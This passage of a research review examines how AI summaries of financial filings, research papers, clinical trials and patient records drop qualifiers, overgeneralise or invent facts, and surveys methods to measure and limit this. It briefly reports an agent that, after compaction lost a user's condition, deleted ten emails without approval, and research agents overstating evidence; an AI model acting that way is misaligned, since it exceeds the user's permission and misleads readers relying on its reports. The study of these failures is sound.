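| Summary from the basic prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from the improved prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Summary chosen by the audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The difference between the two remedies was not statistically significant for either kind of document. When Gemini read the MD&A sections, for instance, the audit had one percentage point fewer flips than the prompt alone (95% confidence interval, 5.7 points fewer to 3.7 points more). Most of the improvement on MD&A sections therefore seems to come from the prompt. The audit also cost more than the prompt alone, at $9.07 against $8.06 for the MD&A sections and about twice as much for the calls.

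For earnings calls, the evidence for either remedy is weak. The improved prompt did not significantly reduce flips with either Gemini or Claude as the reader. The audit produced a barely significant reduction with Gemini and no significant reduction with Claude.

The audit can also miss omissions because it checks only where the two summaries disagree. If both leave out the ended contract, the agent may never find it. A third summary would reduce this risk, but not by much if models tend to leave out the same kinds of facts.

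The improved prompt stated that another model would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgment from the bullets, and instructed the summariser to write bullets that would lead to the same interpretation as the full source. A chatbot that summarises a filing for an investor, a supplier or a journalist usually isn't told what the reader needs to decide, so the improvement from 31.5% to 21.2% may not carry over fully. Even with this prompt, flips on MD&A sections were still about three times as common as on rereading.

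### When the decision on the full text is wrong

Decision preservation treats the judgment made from the full text as correct, but there are good reasons to doubt that it always is. Liu and Liu found that even when a model read a filing directly, an inserted risk disclosure affected its judgment less as they surrounded the disclosure with more unrelated text. The effect became too small to distinguish from noise somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 to 24,000 words). In a test with real disclosures from 20 annual reports, removing the passage from a short excerpt changed the model's judgment, but removing it from the complete report made almost no difference. Larger models remained sensitive to disclosures in longer texts.

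The MD&A sections that Lee and colleagues used averaged perhaps 6,000 words, judging by the length of the summaries, so this problem may have been mild in their test. It would be more serious for a whole annual report. Suppose the report mentions deep inside that the company is about to break the terms of a loan. The AI reader misses this and judges the report neutral. A good summary puts the expected breach in its first bullet, and the reader turns bearish. The test counts this flip against the summary, even though the summary led to a better decision.

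A summary placed next to the source may therefore work better than one that replaces it. Liu and Liu restored the disclosure's influence by restating its key facts in a structured form just before the model made its judgment, with the filing still available. In a 128,000-token filing, this raised the disclosure's effect on the probability of recommending a sale to 8.5 percentage points. Repeating the passage word for word did little. But 8.5 points is more than twice the disclosure's 3.2-point effect in the short filing, so the restatement may have made the model give the disclosure too much weight, though it is hard to say which effect is the right size.

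Lee and colleagues offer some evidence on whether preserving decisions also leads to better forecasts. They tried their audit inside a commercial product that forecasts share prices for institutional investors, and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of companies by next-quarter returns. Forecasts from audited summaries scored 8.3% higher than forecasts from the full disclosures and 23.8% higher than those from basic summaries. These figures imply that forecasts from basic summaries scored about 13% lower than those from the full disclosures.

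This result deserves much less weight than the flip rates. The researchers do not name the product, though they had enough access to build their method into it. Several work for companies in the field, including LinqAlpha and LG AI Research. They report only relative improvements, without margins of error, for disclosures that about 100 companies made during three quarters. If the correlation was 0.05, for example, an 8.3% improvement would raise it to only 0.054.

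The result also fits poorly with the standard it is meant to support. If summaries led to better forecasts than the full text, then at least some forecasts were better than the ones the full text produced, and so must have differed from them.

Decision preservation can also be too lenient. If the invented company had kept its contract, a summary that reported growth of 21% instead of 12% might pass because it left a decision to invest unchanged. A summary that said only "The outlook is good" could pass too, so the standard has to be combined with claim checking. The result also depends on whose decision is considered. A shareholder may ignore a rise in short-term debt that would stop a bank from lending, so a summary that omitted the rise could preserve the shareholder's decision but change the bank's.

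### What happens with human investors

The readers in this test were AI models, and Lee and colleagues leave checks against human judgment to future work. A human investor would already know something about the company, its share price and other news, which might reduce the effect of a poor summary. But professional investors may also overlook a missing comparison, especially when they use summaries to save time.

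Experiments with people have instead mostly tested whether summaries help them predict what happens next. The largest seems to be *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality*, a December 2024 paper by Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn, Eric So and two others. LeCompte describes its design and main result in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*. Participants read either raw transcripts of earnings calls or GPT-4o summaries written for sophisticated or unsophisticated investors, without learning which companies these covered. They then predicted whether earnings would rise or fall over the next year. Summaries matched to the reader's level improved accuracy over raw transcripts by 18% for sophisticated participants and 7% for unsophisticated ones.

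*AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (Muhn, 2024), the registration of what appears to be the same experiment, describes the scoring rule and a planned 1,800 participants in the main part. Participants predicted whether earnings would rise or fall on a scale from −5 (certain to fall) to +5 (certain to rise). The researchers converted each answer to a number from 0 to 1, so +3 becomes 0.8. The error for that answer is 0.2 if earnings then rose and 0.8 if they fell. The score is calculated without using the full text, so a summary that led people to a different decision than the transcript would have would get credit if the new decision was better.

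MIT News quotes a TechCrunch report that investors who used the summaries earned higher returns. The investors were dividing a hypothetical $1,000 between two shares and cash. The results are encouraging but need replication. Three of the five researchers also wrote the withdrawn paper *Bloated Disclosures*.

*Automatic summarization of earnings releases*, a 2019 paper that predates today's language models, compared summaries made by algorithms with those that managers write for their own earnings releases. The algorithms' summaries were generally less positive, often without losing relevant information. Individual investors who received one alongside the full release valued the company lower and were more confident in their valuations. A summary can therefore affect people's judgment even when they have the source. The lower valuations may have been more accurate if the managers' summaries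 were too positive.

*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) also judged texts, in this case daily market digests, by what readers did with them. Three experienced investors and three AI models used each digest to pick shares they were confident would move by the next close or opening. One of the investors was right between 40% and 57% of the time, depending on the digest. Scoring against real prices avoids treating the full text as the right answer. But prices also move for reasons that no document contains, and three people are too few to tell whether a digest was good or the investors were lucky.

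Market data are less encouraging than the experiments. *Mitigate Information Asymmetry?* (Ko, Gao and Leung, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that analysts' forecasts became less accurate and more spread out after Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of earnings calls, with a larger effect for big companies. Other changes at the time could have contributed, so the evidence is only suggestive. The wider spread is surprising because a common worry is that shared summaries will make everyone think alike. In an interview for *New Research Group Examines Whether AI Will Lead to Better Finance Decisions* (Krass, 2025), Eric So of MIT asks whether a crowd loses some of its wisdom when everyone sees "the same three bullet points". His group had tested this on AI models and was planning an experiment with people.

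### Summaries made from summaries

Many readers are more than one step away from the filing. A model may summarise a news story about an earnings release, or build an industry report from its earlier notes on each company. If each step drops some qualifiers, the losses could accumulate. Liu and Liu's chunking workflow is a simple example from finance, since its notes omitted the risk disclosure.

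Most other evidence comes from AI agents that work on long tasks. When an agent has almost run out of room for text, its software replaces the work so far with a summary and continues from there. This is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules through repeated rounds of compaction. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first round and about two after the tenth.

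The decline is slower than the first round would suggest. If every round lost a third of the remaining rules, only about 0.05 of the original three would be left after ten rounds (3 × (⅔)¹⁰), but about one survived. Most of the loss probably happens in the first summary, because a rule that makes it into a short text is easy to copy into the next one. If financial summaries behave the same way, the first summary of a filing deserves the most scrutiny.

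The rules that disappear resemble qualifiers because they limit how the agent should carry out the main task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which software summarises a conversation about clearing out emails. The summary keeps the task of deleting promotional messages and spam but omits a condition the user set, and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval. In a test with conditions that real users had given to coding agents, at most 28.6% remained after summarisation.

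*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of AI models, mainly by translating them back and forth, and found that longer chains generally caused more distortion. Tighter prompts and less random output reduced the distortion. These results may not apply directly to summaries, because a summary, unlike a translation, is supposed to leave content out.

A second round of summarising can reduce the number of changed decisions. Lee and colleagues also had a model merge two summaries of the same document without seeing the document. The merged version changed 25.6% of the decisions on MD&A sections, compared with 31.5% for a single basic summary of about the same length. The second summary presumably supplied facts that the first had left out. If each summary is made only from the previous one, a lost qualifier cannot be recovered.

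One remedy is to store qualifiers separately instead of summarising them. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a tool that extracts the user's conditions and stores them apart from the summary of the task. A financial tool could similarly store each important figure with its caveats and comparisons, and copy them unchanged into every later summary. It would still have to identify the right caveats on the first reading. Going back to the filing for each new summary avoids relying on that first reading, but requires processing the whole document again.

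## Summaries of research papers, clinical trials and patient records

Summaries of medical and scientific documents also lose qualifiers, often about whom a study tested and for how long. A trial may show that a drug lowered blood sugar in teenagers over six months, while a summary reports only that the drug lowers blood sugar. A doctor who reads only the summary has no reason to hesitate before prescribing the drug to a younger child or for years of use.

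### When "worked" becomes "works"

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals such as the *Lancet*, and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 and Claude 2. The newer ones, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

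Two experts marked whether each abstract, article and summary contained a generalised conclusion, meaning one with any of these features:

- it describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
- it gives a result in the present tense, where the past tense would confine it to the people studied;
- it recommends an action, where the result only describes what happened.

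"Patients in the trial benefited from the therapy" is a restricted conclusion, and "the therapy benefits patients" is a generalised one. Peters and Chin-Yee took the source as the standard and did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader wording, so their test measures faithfulness rather than truth.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, omitting the doses, the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

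The table shows the share of 100 medical texts that contained a generalised conclusion, first when the researchers asked only for a summary and then when they also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
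| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |

Most models did worse when asked to be accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this is like people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but nobody has tested that explanation. Setting the models' randomness to zero reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, though chat apps seldom let users change that setting.

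For the full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts', but the ratio of shares would be smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would have, a little over twice the share. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding comparison, since its experts have less reason to exaggerate than press officers and journalists do.

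Most of the errors were overgeneralisations. ChatGPT-4o's summaries broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 80 medical abstracts that had restricted conclusions, but narrowed those of only 3 of the 20 that had generalised ones. Random errors would probably have been more evenly split.

It is less clear how serious the broadening was. In the breakdown for the four older models, the number of summaries that broadened a restricted abstract always equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Generic statements and recommendations are normally in the present tense too, so the score may largely be a count of tense changes. Some of these changes matter little. One abstract's finding that coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats became, in a summary, a statement that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently on the second version, and many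 scientists write that way. Of the 100 abstracts from the general science journals, 88 already contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them. The high rates therefore apply to medicine, where authors are more careful about tense. Even for LLaMA 3.3, the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is probably well below 89%.

### Newer models overstate too

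None of those ten models is current. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer ones, though it studied a harder task, in which AI agents answered research questions by searching the web and writing long reports with citations. In the paper, "smoothing" means stating a conclusion that has some support more strongly or broadly than the cited documents warrant. One report claimed that a machine learning technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the evidence, it only reduces.

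To measure smoothing, one AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each main conclusion, and a second searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more counting as materially misleading. On the largest set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, about half for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. A person who scored a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the absolute rates may be too high.

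Claude models were the most faithful in the 2025 study, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommended them for summarising science. In the 2026 study, GPT models did better than Claude. The tasks in the two studies are too different to show that either family changed, but advice about which model to trust does not carry over from one task to another.

Part of the problem was that the agents had not read most of what they cited. Luna opened 19% of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on search snippets for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full documents and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

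| Condition | Luna: conclusions scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

An instruction can therefore reduce overstatement, despite the 2025 result. The newer instruction probably helped because it named the fault to avoid, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" did not specify what counted as an inaccuracy. The newer instruction also worked much better when the models had the text they needed to follow it.

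Some of the overstatement may occur because models rate broader sentences as better. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions and generic statements higher than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic wording for reporting science, while the people surveyed clearly disliked it.

A summary can be faithful to a paper's abstract and still overstate the paper, because the abstract may itself overstate the findings. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model compare the strength of the main claim in different parts of the same papers. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, where authors weigh their results. A standard for research summaries should therefore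 name the full paper as the source wherever the model has access to it.

### Unsupported claims about clinical trials

A trial's record in a public register is less persuasive in tone than its abstract, so there is less exaggeration to copy. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used the records of 200 completed trials of treatments for cancer, mental illness and type 2 diabetes from the US register ClinicalTrials.gov. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each record for doctors, patients and payers such as insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. Williams instructed the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

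One annotator then compared 51 of the summaries with their records and scored each on six dimensions:

- factual accuracy, meaning correct numbers;
- coverage of the main outcomes;
- fair presentation of risks and side effects;
- correct statistical claims;
- absence of unsupported claims;
- balance between favourable and unfavourable results.

A score of 3 meant full faithfulness, 2 a minor fault that would not materially mislead, and 1 a clear violation. The summaries scored lowest on unsupported claims, with an average of 1.55, so at least 23 of the 51 must have scored 1 on that dimension. They averaged 2.29 on factual accuracy, 2.71 on balance and 2.73 on statistical claims.

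These scores depend on one person's idea of an unsupported claim. Suppose a summary adds a correct sentence about how a cancer drug works that is not in the record. A strict annotator would score this as a clear violation, while a lenient one might give it a 2 because it misleads nobody about the trial. Without a second annotator, readers cannot tell how much the 1.55 reflects the models and how much it reflects the annotator. The ranking of the dimensions is probably more reliable than the scores themselves, since the same person applied the same scale to all six.

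Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a small claim checker, and its scores had almost no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Williams argues that the checker passes plausible additions because they contradict nothing in the record. But a working checker should give such additions low scores, because the record does not imply them. The average support score was only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, depending on the model, which suggests that this checker missed the evidence for many supported sentences. The result is stronger evidence against using a small general checker on trial records than against claim checking as a method.

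For the same reason, the paper's proposed remedy remains unproven. Giving the models related research abstracts as background raised the average support score by 0.0125. This increase is statistically significant because there were so many summaries, but it is tiny, and the score cannot detect the main fault.

### Errors in notes of medical consultations

An unsupported remark about a drug's mechanism and an invented dose would both score 1 on a strict reading of that scale. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, separated such errors by how much harm they could cause. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes.

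The study comprised 18 experiments, most of which varied how GPT-4 turned transcripts of mock primary care consultations into notes. Each experiment produced 25 notes, for a total of 12,999 sentences. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript and marked anything the transcript did not support, including anything it contradicted, as a hallucination. They also looked for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was *major* if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and *minor* otherwise.

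| | Number | Rate | Major | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 | 1.47% of note sentences | 84 (44%) | 0.19 |
| Omissions | 1,712 | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 286 (17%) | 0.64 |

The two rates have different denominators, and the transcripts contained almost four times as many sentences as the notes. There were nine omissions for every hallucination. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions still made up more than three-quarters of the major errors. A developer who concentrated on hallucinations would therefore leave most of the major errors in place.

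Inventions made up 43% of the hallucinations, and negations, in which the note denied a relevant fact, made up 30%. The negations, which worried the researchers most, appeared mainly in the plan for the patient's care, where a colleague may follow them as instructions.

Changes to the prompts had large effects. These are the results for four of the experiments, each with 25 notes:

| Approach | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
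|---|---|---|---|
| Template with general warnings (experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| List of facts extracted first, then a note (experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Template with detailed style rules (experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Fixed data fields with detailed style rules (experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in experiment 3 told the model that every decision was "life or death". Experiment 8 replaced that line with specific rules to keep quantities, avoid generalising terms, record every important negative finding, and always state whether the patient has drug allergies. In large part, these rules protect qualifiers. As with the research reports, naming the content to keep seems to have worked better than stressing the importance of accuracy.

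Extracting facts first made the notes less precise, although it was meant to make them more precise. Liu and Liu's chunk-by-chunk notes on company filings failed in a similar way.

The best prompts may work less well on new consultations, because the researchers reused a small set of transcripts while refining them. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the large fall in omissions. The prompts in experiments 3 and 8 also differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot show which rule helped.

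Asgari and colleagues describe their best error rates as lower than those of human note-takers. The AI figures count only major errors, while the human figures, from an earlier estimate of one error and four omissions in the average note, include errors of all sizes. Experiment 11 still has fewer omissions when minor ones are included, about two per note, but different reviewers produced the earlier estimate. When the researchers had clinicians write notes from the study's transcripts, those notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the AI notes.

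### Omissions dominate in patient records

A hospital record is much longer than one consultation, so a summary has to leave out far more of it. In 2026, *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 sets of comments by ten physicians on summaries from a tool built into their records system. The physicians' comments were mostly positive, and when they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. *OmitEHR* gives the totals as 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

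One of those few hallucinations was potentially dangerous. A summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when the record described it as "moderate". Severity helps determine whether a patient needs a new valve, so the error could lead a physician to choose the wrong treatment.

Physicians who comment on summaries during their work will miss many omissions. *OmitEHR* looked for omissions systematically in Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays. For each summary, its software picked the ten most likely omissions, and two clinicians checked them against the full record. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, whereas the physicians in the chart review study had reported about 0.3. The two studies' summaries differed in type and length, but much of the gap probably comes from the method,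 so a low omission count may only reflect a less thorough search.

Newer models seem to have reduced fabrications more than omissions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, published in June 2026, compared ward-round records written by models and physicians for patients with acute poisoning. Records by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 contained an average of 0.24 and 0.26 fabrications, about the same as the 0.28 in physicians' records. But the models' records had 1.45 and 1.62 omissions, compared with 0.68 for the physicians. Under a standard that only forbade fabrications, the models would score about the same as the physicians.

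### What a harm grade adds to an error count

Error counts are hard to compare even within medicine. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 papers on the subject with hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range must come from counting errors in different units, such as per sentence or per note. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged 29 sentences, so an error rate of 1.47% per sentence would leave a hallucination in about a third of them if errors were independent. Only one of the 30 papers analysed the risk to patients.

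An error count can also make the errors seem more serious than they are. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations and 47% omitted something clinically relevant, but the average potential for harm was low.

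*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays. Reviewers scored potential harm from 0 to 7, both for individual errors and for each summary as a whole. The average error was about equally harmful in both groups, at 1.35 for the AI and 1.34 for the physicians. As a whole, the AI summaries scored higher for harm, at 0.84 compared with 0.36, most likely because they contained more errors. Six errors in the AI summaries and five in the physicians' reached a score of 4, meaning possible permanent harm, but only one whole summary scored that high. A summary can therefore receive a low overall harm score even if it contains a serious error.

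An average score across many summaries can also hide serious errors in a few of them. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review from November 2026, describes a pilot study of 356 AI notes written from recorded consultations. In 5.3% of them, or about 19 notes, an error could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it. A hospital would need to know about those 19 even if the average note was good.

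Results were milder in a test in routine care at one Stanford hospital unit, where an AI tool drafted a summary of each patient's stay for the physician to use or ignore. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the drafts as safe, with rare errors. According to the clinical reference service epocrates, physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges, and of 100 drafts with detailed safety feedback, they rated 88 as posing no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm. The physicians knew their patients, which helped them notice errors. But they gave detailed feedback on only about a quarter of the discharges, and may have been too busy to compare each draft with the whole record.

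The major/minor grade closely resembles materiality in securities law, because both depend on whether an error matters to someone making a decision. But a clinical error is major only if it could change the diagnosis or treatment. In that respect the grade is closer to a decision flip, though it relies on a clinician's judgment rather than an experiment.

For major errors, Asgari and colleagues added a second step adapted from safety rules for medical devices. They rated the consequence on five levels, from minor harm to one patient to the death of several, and combined that rating with the likelihood of the error. The test in *Basic v. Levinson* also combines likelihood with consequence, but it uses the likelihood of the event itself. The clinical scale uses how often the software makes the error, so it rates the software more than the individual note. Knowing that such errors are rare doesn't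 help someone who has already found a wrong dose in a patient's note.

Graders also judge an error's harm as if nobody will correct it. This is the right choice for a summary that people will read in place of its source. The doctor who was in the room normally reviews a consultation note, but the next doctor to treat the patient wasn't there and may have only the note.

The method has limits outside patient care. The harm from the statement "dulaglutide is effective and safe" depends on the doctor who reads it and the patient being treated, and a research summary may reach thousands of both. Harm is also narrower than importance, because a patient may care a great deal that a trial found no improvement in quality of life even if omitting this would injure nobody. A standard for research summaries needs the wider test of materiality, which covers both good and bad news.

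### How far experts agree on the grades

A harm grade is useful only if different experts would give roughly the same one. Simple percentages of agreement exaggerate this when most errors fall into one grade. If two reviewers each marked a sixth of omissions as major at random, about the share in the Tortus AI study, they would still agree on 72% of them. Researchers often correct for chance with Cohen's kappa:

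κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If those reviewers actually agreed on 86% of omissions, kappa would be (0.86 − 0.72) ÷ 0.28, or 0.5. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the experts judged | Study | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a conclusion is generalised | Peters and Chin-Yee | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Whether a summary covers a sentence from the record | *OmitEHR* | 0.65 |
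| Whether a conclusion materially overstates its evidence | Singha Roy and colleagues | 0.62 |

Agreement is higher on the question about grammar than on those about meaning and importance. None of these figures measures agreement on harm, which may well be lower still because a reviewer has to predict what another clinician would do with the faulty note and how that would affect the patient. The Tortus AI article gives no figure for how often its two reviewers agreed before the senior clinician stepped in. That clinician's decisions made the final grades consistent, but another senior clinician might have drawn the line between major and minor elsewhere.

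When raters disagree on a finer scale, their scores may still be close. In Singha Roy and colleagues' study, two people gave the same score to 58% of 73 claims, but their scores were within one point for 96%. Experts may well agree that omitting a penicillin allergy is worse than omitting travel history, even if they disagree about whether omitting the travel history is a major error. If so, comparing two summaries of the same record would be more reliable than certifying either one as free of major errors.

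How researchers handle disagreement between reviewers also affects the published numbers. *OmitEHR* counted an omission if at least one of its two clinicians confirmed it, and requiring both would have lowered its figure of 5.6 omissions per summary. The lenient rule makes sense for a warning system, where an unnecessary alert takes a clinician a few seconds to dismiss and a missed allergy could do far more harm. It is safe for comparing AI with physicians only if the same reviewers apply it to both, without knowing who wrote which summary.

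## A statistical guarantee that important content is kept

To count what a summary omits, a checker must first decide what it should have contained. Checkers who decide differently may find different numbers of omissions in the same summary.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes a software method for checking whether a summary contains a given fact, though somebody must first choose which fact to check. The method replaces that fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this changes the probability that an AI model assigns to the summary. The probability should change a lot if the summary contains the fact and hardly at all if it doesn't. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, the method told the two apart 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

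### Scoring a summary against a list of facts

The usual way to measure coverage is to count how many items on a list of key facts the summary contains. The list may come from experts, a human-written summary, or software. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses a collection of reference texts and assumes they contain all the key information. These texts may also contain irrelevant details, so deciding what matters is still a problem.

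*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (Trienes et al., 2025) built its lists from questions that summaries of a given type of document usually answer, such as which treatment a clinical trial tested. A model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into claims. The summary's score on each question was the share of these claims that the summary supported, according to a claim checker.

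The researchers asked 13 models for summaries of 10 to 200 words, reasoning that a model short of space drops what it treats as least important. They also had 18 experts rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. For the six models with detailed results, the rank correlation between the content of the summaries and the experts' ratings averaged 0.25 to 0.35 (1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation). A baseline that selected text at random scored 0.22, so the models matched the experts only slightly better than chance. For example, three physicians all rated a trial's significant statistical results 5, but the prominence of those results in AI summaries corresponded to a rating of only 2.5.

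These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may match people better. The experts also disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for trial abstracts, but at only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, so no model could have matched all the experts. GPT-4o came closer to the experts when it rated the questions directly (0.53) than when it wrote summaries (0.25). This suggests asking a model to score content for importance before anything is cut.

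### Calibrating a cutoff on sample documents

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use such scores without assuming that they are right. They measure how far the scores go wrong on sample documents and then set a cutoff low enough to allow for the errors. The method is a form of conformal prediction, a set of statistical techniques that give a known error rate to the output of any model. It works as follows:

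1. People who know the subject mark the critical sentences in a set of sample documents.
2. A model gives every sentence an importance score, usually between 0 and 1, without seeing the marks.
3. For each sample, software finds the highest cutoff that would still keep enough of the critical sentences.
4. It picks one of these cutoffs, low enough to work for nearly all the samples.
5. In a new document, it keeps every sentence that scores at or above the chosen cutoff, word for word, and deletes the rest.

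The user chooses two numbers. One is *β*, the share of critical sentences that a summary must keep, and the other is *α*, the failure rate the user will accept. The guarantee is:

P(share of critical sentences kept ≥ *β*) ≥ 1 − *α*

With *β* at 80% and *α* at 10%, the summary of a new document has at least a 90% chance of keeping 80% or more of the document's critical sentences. This holds even if the model scores sentences badly, but the summaries are then longer because the cutoff has to be lower.

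### An example with 99 documents

Suppose experts have marked the critical sentences in 99 filings, and each summary must keep at least 80% of its filing's critical sentences. One filing has five critical sentences, which the model scores at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The summary must keep four of them, so the cutoff for this filing can be at most 0.6, the fourth-highest score.

Each of the other 98 filings also has a highest workable cutoff. Software sorts the 99 cutoffs from smallest to largest and takes the tenth, say 0.30. Nine filings needed a lower cutoff, so at 0.30 they would lose too many critical sentences, while the other 90 would keep enough.

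A new filing also has a highest workable cutoff, but it is unknown because nobody has marked the filing's critical sentences. The summary fails only if this cutoff is below 0.30. In that case, at most nine of the samples have lower cutoffs, so the new filing is among the ten lowest of all 100. If it comes from the same source as the samples, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places, so the chance that it is in the bottom ten is 10%. Ties could only reduce the chance of failure, because a filing whose cutoff is exactly 0.30 passes.

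In general, with *n* samples, the software takes the *k*th smallest cutoff, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. The chance of failure is then *k* ÷ (*n* + 1). Taking the eleventh smallest of 99 cutoffs would shorten the summaries but raise the chance of failure to 11%. With eight samples, even the smallest cutoff would fail one time in nine, so a 10% guarantee requires at least nine samples.

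### What the guarantee costs in length

Kuwahara and colleagues tested the method on five collections of documents, one of them in two versions, and calibrated on 100 documents each time. The last column shows how much text the method removed with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, when summaries had to keep 80% of the critical sentences and could miss that target 20% of the time.

| Documents | Source of the marks | Average sentences | Critical | Removed |
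|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls | Experts | 46 | 10% | 37% |
| Chinese customer service chats | Supplied with the data | 26 | 27% | 49% |
| News articles | Software, from human summaries | 31 | 10% | 26% |
| Scientific papers, main parts | Software, from human summaries | 41 | 6% | 41% |
| Scientific papers, full text | Software, from human summaries | 216 | About 1% | 47% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | GPT-4o mini, from existing summaries | 6 | 81% | 14% |

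Across 400 random divisions of the earnings calls into samples and new documents, the average success rate matched the guarantee's target almost exactly. Results for the other collections were similar.

However, the summaries were long. On average, the summary of an earnings call kept 29 of 46 sentences, although only about five were critical. One reason is that the cutoff has to be low enough for the documents the model scores worst, and the same cutoff applies to all the others. Another is that the number of sentences to keep is rounded up. If a call has four critical sentences, 80% of them is 3.2, so the summary must keep all four, and a low score for any one of them pulls the cutoff down. When GPT-4o mini picked the important sentences itself, its selections were shorter for the share of critical sentences they kept, but the user had no control over that share.

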